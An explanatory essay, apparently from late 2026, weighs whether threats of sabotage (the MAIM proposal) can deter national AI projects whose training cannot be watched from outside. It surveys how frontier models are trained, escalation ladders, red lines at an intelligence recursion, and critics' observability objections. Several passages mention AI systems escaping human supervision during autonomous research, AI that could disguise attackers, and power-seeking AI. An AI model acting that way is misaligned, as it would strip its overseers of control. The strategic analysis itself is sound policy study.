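# Can the threat of sabotage deter a national AI project whose training runs cannot be observed from outside?

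## What is to be deterred, and what a threat needs in order to work

Deterrence by threat of sabotage is a proposed way for states to keep one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Each state would watch its rivals' AI projects and threaten to disrupt any that goes too far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the best-known version in *Superintelligence Strategy* and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They expect states to make such threats because a rival that loses control of its AI would endanger every country, while one that keeps control may gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, an advantage large enough to upset the nuclear balance.

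The threat targets computation inside data centres, so whether it can work depends a good deal on the nature of that computation.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Today's frontier models are very large neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Each model has hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine the output. A training run is the computation that sets or improves the weights. It uses many chips at once and can last from hours to months.

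In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, cuts it into short fragments (tokens) and has the network guess each token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses, the software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. The work is far too large for one chip, so thousands of chips each process a share of the batch, then pool their corrections before the next step. To do this, they must constantly exchange data over very fast links. A large run can occupy the chips and their power supply for weeks or months. The staff is small relative to the amount of hardware, and consists of researchers who design the run and engineers who prepare the data and deal with failing machines.

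Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pre-training. The developer gives the model tasks, such as math problems with known answers or programming jobs with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, a grading program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into running the model to produce these attempts. RL needs less raw text than pre-training but more tasks, and people or other models have to write the tasks and the graders. It also requires less coordination between chips, because a group of chips can produce attempts on its own and needs only a fresh copy of the weights from time to time.

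Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. A small group of chips can hold one copy of the model and handle many users' requests, but a company that serves the public runs many copies and needs more chips and power as demand grows. The model's weights are a file, a few terabytes for a model with a trillion weights, and whoever has the file can run the model on any suitable chips. If a saboteur waits until training has finished, the owner can copy the file and store it elsewhere.

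In AI-assisted research, the developer uses finished models to develop the next one. The models write code, suggest changes to the training method and run small experiments to see which changes help. Inference and training therefore go on together, and the human staff do less of the work by hand. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the most extreme form an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Others call much the same thing recursive self-improvement.

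Developers had moved some way in that direction by late 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter *Transformer*, describes a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated development at the American company Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from its competitor OpenAI. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three on the current trajectory. This is one person's judgement, but if he is close to right, the activity most worth deterring may be a company's everyday research, which has no single large run to mark its beginning.

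All these activities consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips do this whatever the purpose. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, or compute, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and inference about two. Training takes more because it runs the network forwards to get a guess and then backwards to trace the error, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward one. A network with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 600 billion operations per token in training and 200 billion in inference.

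An operator can move a chip from one job to another by loading different software, so a large data centre can serve customers one week and train a successor model the next. A data centre equipped only for inference may handle a large pre-training run badly, but the most capable ones have the fast links that pre-training needs and can do every other job as well.

### How deterrence works

To deter people from an act is to make them expect that they will be worse off for it. A deterrent threat takes the form "if you do this, we will do that." The act that triggers the response is the red line, and the other side must be able to recognise it in advance and choose not to do it. "Do not build dangerous AI" is a poor red line, since two governments may sincerely disagree about which AI is dangerous.

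A state that threatens sabotage must be able to carry it out. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe means ranging from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, note that security at the leading projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the models, yet weak enough that rival governments can still see the work and sabotage it.

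Will is the readiness to act and bear the consequences. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on either's territory would be an act of war, so each government may doubt that the other would carry out a threat to launch one. A threat of covert cyber operations is more believable because the attacker risks less. Such an operation may also achieve less, if the victim can repair the damage and restart from a saved copy.

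Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. A state has less reason to fund an expensive training run if it expects a rival to ruin it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as sanctions or the loss of other assets. Sabotage of an AI project looks like denial, but the distinction is less clear because data centres have many uses. Destroying a site to stop a training run also ends the ordinary services that ran there, and the victim may well see this as punishment, or as an attack on its economy.

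Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack, meaning an attack on a rival that is not itself attacking, to stop it from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The same act of sabotage can serve deterrence or prevention. A government that wants to deter announces beforehand what would trigger the sabotage and hopes never to act, whereas one bent on prevention may prefer to keep quiet and strike when it can, regardless of what its rival would have agreed to.

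That difference matters because a deterrent threat also contains a promise, which strategists call assurance, that the rival will leave the government alone if it holds back. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government puts the chance of sabotage at 60 per cent if its project crosses the red line and at 10 per cent if it does not. Restraint then greatly reduces the risk of sabotage. Now suppose that the rival has the same weapons and the same willingness to use them, but its intelligence is so poor that the figures are 60 and 50. Restraint then reduces the risk only slightly, and the government may as well press on, protect its data centres and hope to finish first.

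A threat of sabotage can fail if the government making it misjudges what a project is doing. One such mistake is a false alarm, where the government judges a harmless project to be dangerous. It might see a rival's new data centre run at full load for two months, conclude that a bid for superintelligence is under way and cripple the site, when the operator was only running a popular chatbot. False alarms undermine the assurance that states which hold back will be left alone. The other mistake is a missed detection, where the government fails to notice a dangerous project in time or at all. It might assume the data centre is running a chatbot, then learn from the rival's announcement that the decisive model was trained there. Missed detections undermine the threat itself, because projects cross the line unharmed.

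### What counts as a national project

The phrase "national AI project" can mean a state programme or something much looser. In the *2024 Report to Congress*, all twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, backed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Congress would fund the programme and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the goods the programme needed a "DX rating", the top priority for American defence orders.

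Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. The wartime Manhattan Project built its own secret towns and factories, but its proposed successor would presumably run in commercial data centres or new ones much like them.

Barnett and Scher also sketch a "US National Project" with a larger aim, in which the government races to develop advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They contrast it with a "Light-Touch" world, where private companies lead and the state intervenes little. They thought this world was similar to the situation in May 2025. Many arrangements lie between the two. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation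 usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, the allocation of compute and national-security vetoes rather than with a seizure, and that by this definition it has already begun.

A definition this wide covers most countries with an AI industry. A narrower test is more useful for deterrence, which is whether the government could order the project to stop. A threat works by changing somebody's decision. If a government cannot halt a company's training run, a rival's threat to that government can restrain the run only by frightening the company. By this test, a company's programme counts as national once a government can order it to stop, even if the state owns none of it.

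### Who runs the frontier projects in late 2026

Private companies run the American projects. Anthropic, one of the leaders, listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, is now chief AI officer at Meta, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The federal government is working more closely with these companies but has not taken control of them. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, classes the commitments as voluntary. An executive order issued the same day places no obligations on private parties. It requires federal agencies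 to use the term "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the term no longer implies superintelligence in the strategists' sense when it appears in an official US document.

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Officials then met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the terms call for an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

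None of these steps by itself lets Washington halt a training run, and Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. The closest thing to such a power was still a proposal in November, when a report commissioned by California's governor called for state authority to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Washington can still press companies informally. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* describes how a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic set off fears of nationalisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this very likely on the current trajectory.

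China's frontier developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, are also companies, but it is harder to establish how far Beijing directs them. A joint report by congressional committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concludes that Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download as part of a deliberate national strategy "backed by state policy and capital". That conclusion comes from politicians in a rival country, and it concerns how the models are distributed and funded. State funding gives a government influence, but it does not show that officials choose what a laboratory trains or could stop a run at short notice. Few observers would doubt, however, that the Chinese state could compel a company if it tried.

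Some Chinese computing also takes place outside China. The review commission's 2026 report, as relayed by UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, says that Chinese companies had remote access to Nvidia chips through data centres in third countries, including Malaysia. It also says that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that the gap in computing power between the United States and China remains large. The US Commerce Department moved in mid-November to close off the remote access. While such arrangements last, a state that wanted to sabotage a Chinese project might have to act in a country uninvolved in the dispute.

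Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on AI in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation and that the competition for AI supremacy continues regardless (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. As Bessent describes it, the understanding covers the military use of AI but not the training of models.

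### The question

A threat of sabotage can restrain a project only if carrying it out depends on what the project does, so the threatening state must be able to see what the project does. Barnett and Scher name this as one of their main worries. They expect such a standoff to stay stable only where states have a high degree of visibility into one another's projects and ample means of sabotage. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Even a state that knows where the chips are may not know what they are computing. Frontier companies can train models, serve customers and automate their own research in the same data centers, and their governments' control over them is partial or unclear. The question is whether a rival watching from outside can learn enough, early enough, to sabotage only the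 projects that cross the line.

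## The case that the threat deters even when visibility is poor

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, acknowledges that states see one another's AI projects imperfectly but argues that the threat of sabotage will still restrain a rival. It argues that large projects are easy to spy on and that a government may hold back merely because it fears what others suspect. Spying requires real access to the rival's work, while fear of suspicion requires very little, so the strength of the case depends on how much each contributes to deterrence.

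### Why a rival's project threatens survival

Hendrycks and colleagues see a rival's superintelligence as dangerous whether or not the rival controls it, so a threatened government need not predict which outcome is more likely before deciding to act.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why a controlled superintelligence would be dangerous. They expect a state with sole access to superhuman scientists to develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and perhaps to escape nuclear retaliation altogether. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says AI might design missile defences that stop most of an enemy's surviving warheads, or make the oceans transparent enough to expose nuclear submarines. Hendrycks and Khoja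 write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the technology was for peaceful use.

They think an intelligence recursion is the most plausible route to such dominance. In the interview, Hendrycks supposes that OpenAI has about 200 researchers and then acquires an AI that does research as well as they do. The company could run 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed. A rival only a few months behind might then have far less capable AI. The same process could also leave nobody in control, because people would supervise little of the work.

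This is why the MAIM proposal draws its red line at a recursion rather than at the AI-assisted research that companies already do. Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were developing the next generation by themselves.

A government can fear a recursion without knowing anything about a particular project, but enforcing the red line is harder. Developers hand work over to their models gradually, so an outside government would have to learn how much the human staff still do. Hendrycks and Khoja responded to this worry in comments on Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025). They wrote that a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage", but they did not explain there what an outside observer would discern.

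### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. The top step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens assets unrelated to AI.

Methods of attack differ in how much the attacker has to know. To spoil one training run covertly, a saboteur must find it among the other jobs in the data centre, whereas a missile strike requires only the building's location. A government that knows little can therefore still act, but only by blunter means that harm more bystanders and risk harsher retaliation.

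Ideally, under the proposal, states would stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks calls physical strikes "pretty needless" in the interview, since a state could disrupt a data centre by less hostile means. He also wants countries to build data centres far from cities, so that sabotage affects fewer people. He borrows this idea from "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the practice of aiming weapons at military bases instead of cities.

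A state might try to protect its data centres from sabotage by building them deep underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, which would add several years, a serious delay for a state in a race. They put the total cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which the project would otherwise spend on chips. Large data centres also give off a great deal of heat, which is hard to remove from underground.

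Rivals could also respond during excavation. In the comments beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground data centre under construction. Of the thresholds they mention, this one is the easiest to monitor, because a rival has to notice a very large excavation and judge what it is for but does not have to know what any chip is computing. It would cover an attempt to put a project beyond reach, but not a recursion in an ordinary data centre above ground.

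### A default condition or a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition, meaning that it follows from the ease of spying and sabotage and needs no treaty. In their view, the standoff requires only that states recognise their situation.

The paper's abstract says that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. The authors were more tentative in a TIME op-ed published the same week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that the world "may soon enter" such a dynamic and that they expected it to become the default. Hendrycks was even more tentative in the interview. He said he was describing where the world might be later, and was not claiming that China already thought this way.

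These statements are consistent if "default" refers to vulnerability. Two countries may each be able to cripple the other's data centres before either government has changed its plans in response. Deterrence begins only when a government expects sabotage and holds back for that reason.

By late 2026 there was little public sign that this had happened. In a September Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and describes both powers as hurtling forward. A newspaper column is weak evidence of what governments privately fear. MAIM also allows competition short of the red line, so a fast race does not prove that either side would cross it. The proposal was still in dispute in October, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) referred readers to "different views" on it.

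Critics complained that the paper mixed a forecast with a recommendation. The comments beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay concede that the paper could have been clearer, and separate the two. The forecast is that states can watch and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of computing, and will want to do so if they fear a large gap in capability or a loss of control. The recommendation is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes, for example by keeping their computing centralised, disclosing what it does and not hardening it against attack. The paper states that it describes a dynamic and does not call for attacks.

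Delaney, one of the two critics, later put numbers on the forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China makes the threats. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that it will act on that fear, and if it acts, about a 60 per cent chance that America will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent.

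The figures are Delaney's own judgement, and he notes that the premises influence one another. He also counts China as acting only if its attacks delay American development by at least six months. Taken literally, this excludes cases where the threat works and China never has to attack, so his estimate may understate the chance of deterrence.

A person can accept the forecast and reject the recommendation, or the reverse. Delaney notes that whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe and how much one minds sharing the future with the rival power. For those who favour MAIM, he suggests that countries stop short of the very highest level of computer security, partly so that rivals can see into their projects. This advice is part of the recommendation, not the forecast, and it shows that supporters of MAIM see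 poor visibility as a problem they would like to reduce.

By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had changed their position. They described a "default regime of unstructured preemption", which MAIM's proposals are meant to turn into something more stable. On this later account, states by default scramble to sabotage each other first, and they have to build stable deterrence through red lines, communication and eventually verification (agreed checks on what each side is doing). This claim is more modest than the original, and it gives states less reason to rely on the standoff before those measures are in place.

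### Why partial sight might be enough

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the largest projects cannot stay secret. In the interview he says nobody can build a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert without satellites seeing it, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He also calls the United States "basically an open book" to Chinese spies. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax".

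These claims suggest that a rival knows more than its satellites could show, because its spies can read what the researchers write to one another. If so, the difficulty of judging a data centre from outside matters less, though the claims do not show that a threat can work without knowledge of the rival's project. Most of the evidence also concerns what China can learn about American companies. Hendrycks says that Washington should improve its own spying on foreign programmes, which implies that America knows less about China's projects than China knows about America's. China could then base its threats on good information while America had to rely on poor information.

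Poor security may also be temporary, but Hendrycks thinks that protection strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years. He also thinks it would make a company less competitive, because much of the staff would need security clearance or have to be dismissed. A more cautious view in the comments beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay is that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but does not seem to be a problem while security is terrible and frontier data centres are few.

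Another argument is that ambiguous threats can deter, and that they would require much less of the watcher. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence requires a precise line announced in advance. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to find out how destructive is enough. They also compare red lines to the word "reasonable" in law, which restrains people even though no statute defines it exactly. Delaney observes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that this uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful.

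The strategist Thomas Schelling described a similar effect during the Cold War, as Kluth recounts. Two adversaries stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to strike one on purpose, because both would burn, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In the same way, a government that doubts its rival would ever calmly order an attack might still avoid a recursion because it fears that a suspicious rival might order one in a crisis.

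The power grid is a weaker precedent than it looks. In the interview, Hendrycks says great powers also leave each other's grids alone because their economies depend on each other, so their restraint does not prove that ambiguous threats deter attacks. Also, everybody knows when a grid goes down, and the only doubt is whether the outage is bad enough to provoke a response, whereas a government watching for a recursion may not know whether anything has happened at all.

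Ambiguity also weakens the assurance that a threat must contain, because a government that cannot tell where the line is cannot be sure that holding back will keep it safe. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat triggered by a vacuous threshold such as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations, and they want continuing talks to make the line clearer over time. Fear of being suspected can therefore make up for some of what the watcher doesn't know, but only if that fear depends on what the suspected government does.

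Where talks have failed, Hendrycks and Khoja expect a rival to learn from limited sabotage that it has gone too far and that worse may follow. Delaney similarly argues that China would probably start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before a wider war. The state carrying out the sabotage has to know enough to act at roughly the right moment, but a mistimed act of limited sabotage would do less harm than a missile strike.

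To be deterred, the victim has to understand the message. If a covert operation passes for a hardware fault, it slows the project, but the owner learns nothing from it. The secrecy that protects the attacker may therefore prevent the sabotage from communicating anything. Even an owner that detects an attack still has to work out who was responsible and which of its activities caused offence.

Wildeford and Delaney objected to MAIM on the grounds that nuclear deterrence works partly because the victim knows whom to punish and can be confident of punishing them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning the ability to establish who carried out an attack, because it threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. They conclude that rivals do not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike,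 and that the risk of losing the project can deter its owner regardless of who the saboteur is.

The reply is sound as an account of deterrence by denial, because sabotage can ruin a training run even if the owner never learns who did it. But the saboteur must still know what to attack, and the reply does not remove that need. Anonymity also weakens the bargain, because a government that does not know who attacked it does not know whose conditions to meet, and an unknown attacker cannot promise to stop. MAIM can work without attribution if it only blocks projects, but it needs attribution if attacks on the lower rungs of its escalation ladder are meant to communicate a message.

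Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing, since giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state that kept racing. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, even if nobody attacked, leaving less for research. Threats tied to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, might also push it towards safer ones.

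This argument depends least on rivals being able to observe the project. A state spends money on guards and secure buildings, and adopts slower working practices, because it fears what its rivals may do, whether or not they know much about its project. The threat therefore makes racing more expensive and difficult, which may delay the project but does not stop a state willing to accept those burdens.

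Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its projects, refuses transparency and ignores the early steps of escalation gives its rivals "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. That combination might well be revealing, but hardening alone is not. As Barnett and Scher observe, a company with no plans for dominance also has good reason to keep out criminals and terrorists. A rival that treats all hardening as evidence of a dangerous project will therefore raise many false alarms.

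### Deterrence as an alternative to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who are not proponents of MAIM, give the threat qualified support in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing to AGI is not in any country's interest, and they examine deterrence as one way to stop a rival from racing. They start with a simple game in which two countries each choose whether to race. They assign payoffs to the outcomes and revise them as the argument proceeds, warning that only the order of the numbers matters.

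| A country's payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, racing gives a country a better outcome whatever its rival does. In the middle row, a race between two countries is worth less, because haste makes war and loss of control more likely. In the bottom row, racing alone is also worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a leader may struggle to get far enough ahead, partly because rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

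Even in the bottom row, racing never does worse than restraint. If the rival holds back, both choices yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A believable threat of sabotage could make restraint the better choice when the rival also holds back, for instance by reducing the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 2. But the country must also believe that its rival will hold back, which again depends on what each can see of the other.

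Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves serious consideration, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. They expect it to slow progress for a time but not stop it, because better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the computing power a dangerous project needs until it no longer required large data centres. The delay could give researchers time to make AI safer, but a hostile standoff might also encourage governments to build AI systems that seek power over their rivals. They do not claim to know which effect would be larger.

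The main worry is escalation. Governments are likely to guard important projects more closely, and AI itself may help by finding and fixing weaknesses in software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage became infeasible, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left. A country might then consider firing on a data centre, at the risk of nuclear war, because it wrongly believed that its rival was training its most advanced system there. It might make this mistake because the rival had begun to hide its work. States with weak cyber forces could reach this point sooner, since they would run out of milder options first.

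The warning limits when partial visibility is enough. A government can act on uncertain evidence when its response is small and the damage can be repaired, and Hendrycks and Khoja's case for ambiguity and early warnings relies on such responses. A missile strike on a nuclear power would require far more confidence. But the security measures that keep saboteurs out of a project also keep out spies, so a government left with only missiles would probably know less about its target than it did when it had milder options.

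## The case that a threat fails without a red line that can be watched

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that a government may want to cripple a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. But they doubt that threatening to do so would restrain the rival, because neither side could confidently tell when the rival had crossed the red line.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis sets out this doubt most systematically in *Refining MAIM*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in April 2025. He draws on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, who works at RAND, an American policy research institute, and lists seven conditions for a successful threat:

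1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The target believes that the threatening state is able to act.
5. The target believes that it is willing to act.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target stands to gain.
7. The target takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

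Abecassis illustrates the terms with American efforts to keep China from invading Taiwan. The unwanted action is a large-scale attack, and the implicit red line is the start of that attack. The United States deliberately leaves its response ambiguous, but an invasion, like a failure of the power grid, would be obvious to everyone.

### Automated research as a red line

Abecassis thinks MAIM does worst on the three conditions that concern the red line. MAIM's red line would be an intelligence recursion, which he objects is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". An AI that develops software on its own is an acceptable product, but it may be only a short step from one that builds a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. A foreign government would have to notice that step and respond before the rival completed it, and he thinks it is practically impossible to monitor in that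 much detail and react that quickly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They add that if a recursion proved too late a red line, inspection could help states agree on earlier ones. The first point matters a good deal, since a process lasting a year is far easier to interrupt than one lasting a week. But rivals can use only the time that remains after they notice the recursion has begun.

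It is hard to notice when AI assistance turns into recursion because research becomes automated gradually. Suppose a company's models run a tenth of its experiments in spring, a quarter in autumn and half the following year, while its staff review less and less of the work. A rival could follow every change and still find no date on which recursion began. Strategists call this "salami slicing", because each step is too small to justify a war. Abecassis sees the same difficulty in deterrence over Ukraine and Taiwan. Delaney describes a hardware version, in which the United States adds computing capacity and enlarges its training runs little by little, so that China never sees a jump it could respond to.

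Abecassis gives three reasons why a government would not gain much by drawing the line earlier, at the development of a model capable of automating research.

AI abilities tend to improve together. A developer that tries to build the best programming model will probably also make it better at AI research, even without aiming to. A red line that covered gains in AI research ability would therefore have to cover gains in programming too, including much of the ordinary progress that MAIM is meant to allow.

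Developers also cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. Abecassis gives the example that they have not known beforehand how good a new model would be at finding software vulnerabilities. If a red line is set at a given level of skill, a company might therefore cross it by accident, and its government could hardly have ordered it to stop in time.

Finally, a model can improve after its main training has ended. Developers can train it further or connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, and it may then be able to do much more than earlier tests showed. Even an honest and competent inspector's findings could be wrong a few months later.

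Even the developers, who have direct access to the model, face these problems. A foreign government has to judge from a distance, partly by interpreting what spies report about the developers' opinions. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspection, but Abecassis points out that the threat needs a trigger that the threatening state can already see.

### What a watching government would measure

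A government that cannot observe a recursion directly has to infer it from other evidence. Jason Ross Arnold finds four difficulties with this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), concerning the choice of indicators, the speed of progress, the dispersal of the work and the effects of spying.

The MAIM proposal emphasises chips, compute and data centres. Arnold thinks governments should track all three, but he also thinks new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's surprisingly cheap model suggested in January 2025. He would also watch the supply of talent and energy. A government that relied on hardware alone might see China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that a bid for superintelligence had begun, when Beijing was preparing a nationwide cloud service.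 Or it might miss a new model design that let China move ahead with the chips it already had.

The argument that monitoring can miss a project is stronger than the argument that counting chips is useless. A better algorithm reduces the hardware a project needs, but a developer with many chips can use the same algorithm on all of them. Chip counts are therefore still evidence of who could attempt a recursion, even when they don't reveal who is attempting one.

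Arnold worries that a breakthrough could be over before a rival clearly understood what was happening. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja's longer projections are again the natural reply. Delaney notes that China may not see progress coming if it is too fast, but that if it is too slow, America may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

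Noticing also requires a government to understand what it sees. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Beijing could have accurate reports of an American project and fail to grasp why the project matters. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either government would be confident enough in the theory behind MAIM to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many American security analysts already know the argument and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. That may be true of analysts, but political leaders would decide whether to attack.

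Arnold also expects the work to spread over many places. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. American spies have the harder task because China is a closed state whose companies must assist it on demand. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which lets anyone examine them.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, leaves this problem to AI-assisted inspection, which it predicts will help in a distant future when AI development needs less centralised computing. Arnold replies that the tools do not exist and may arrive too late. His dozen laboratories make it hard to learn of every promising idea, but finding a recursion that needs a huge fleet of AIs is less difficult because, as Delaney observes, computing is still very centralised.

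### Spying as a provocation

Any threat that depends on secret information gives both sides a reason to spy, and Arnold thinks the spying could itself lead to escalation. An agent with enough access to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence probably has enough access to steal its methods, and the rival cannot easily tell whether the agent came to assess or to steal. It will respond with secrecy and counterespionage, and perhaps with false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is, so the watcher ends up knowing less. Washington and Moscow tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold notes that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

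One defender of MAIM, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, treats theft more favourably. The commenter argues that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so stealing the rival's model reduces the danger and is arguably a mild form of sabotage. This could reassure a state that is behind, if it has enough computing power to use the stolen model. The state whose model was stolen would probably disagree and tighten its security.

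Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that spying on rival AI programmes is part of an intelligence service's job and needs no theory of deterrence to justify it. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would cause the spying, but the practical difficulty remains, because a state that expects spies to guide saboteurs has more reason to keep them out than one that fears only for its trade secrets.

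### The contrast with a nuclear launch

Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made this deterrence work and check whether each is present in AI.

| What supports nuclear deterrence | What they find in the case of AI |
|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line, the launch of an attack | No such event, because progress is gradual |
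| Warning of an incoming attack | Projects may be secret, and even open ones are hard to assess |
| Knowledge of who attacked | Advanced AI could disguise the attacker |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Near-certainty that retaliation succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the victim may rebuild or move the work |
| Weapons that do not act on their own | People could plausibly lose control of the AI |
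| A shared understanding of the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They liken it instead to American efforts to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They also note that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though real conditions have departed from its assumptions in several ways.

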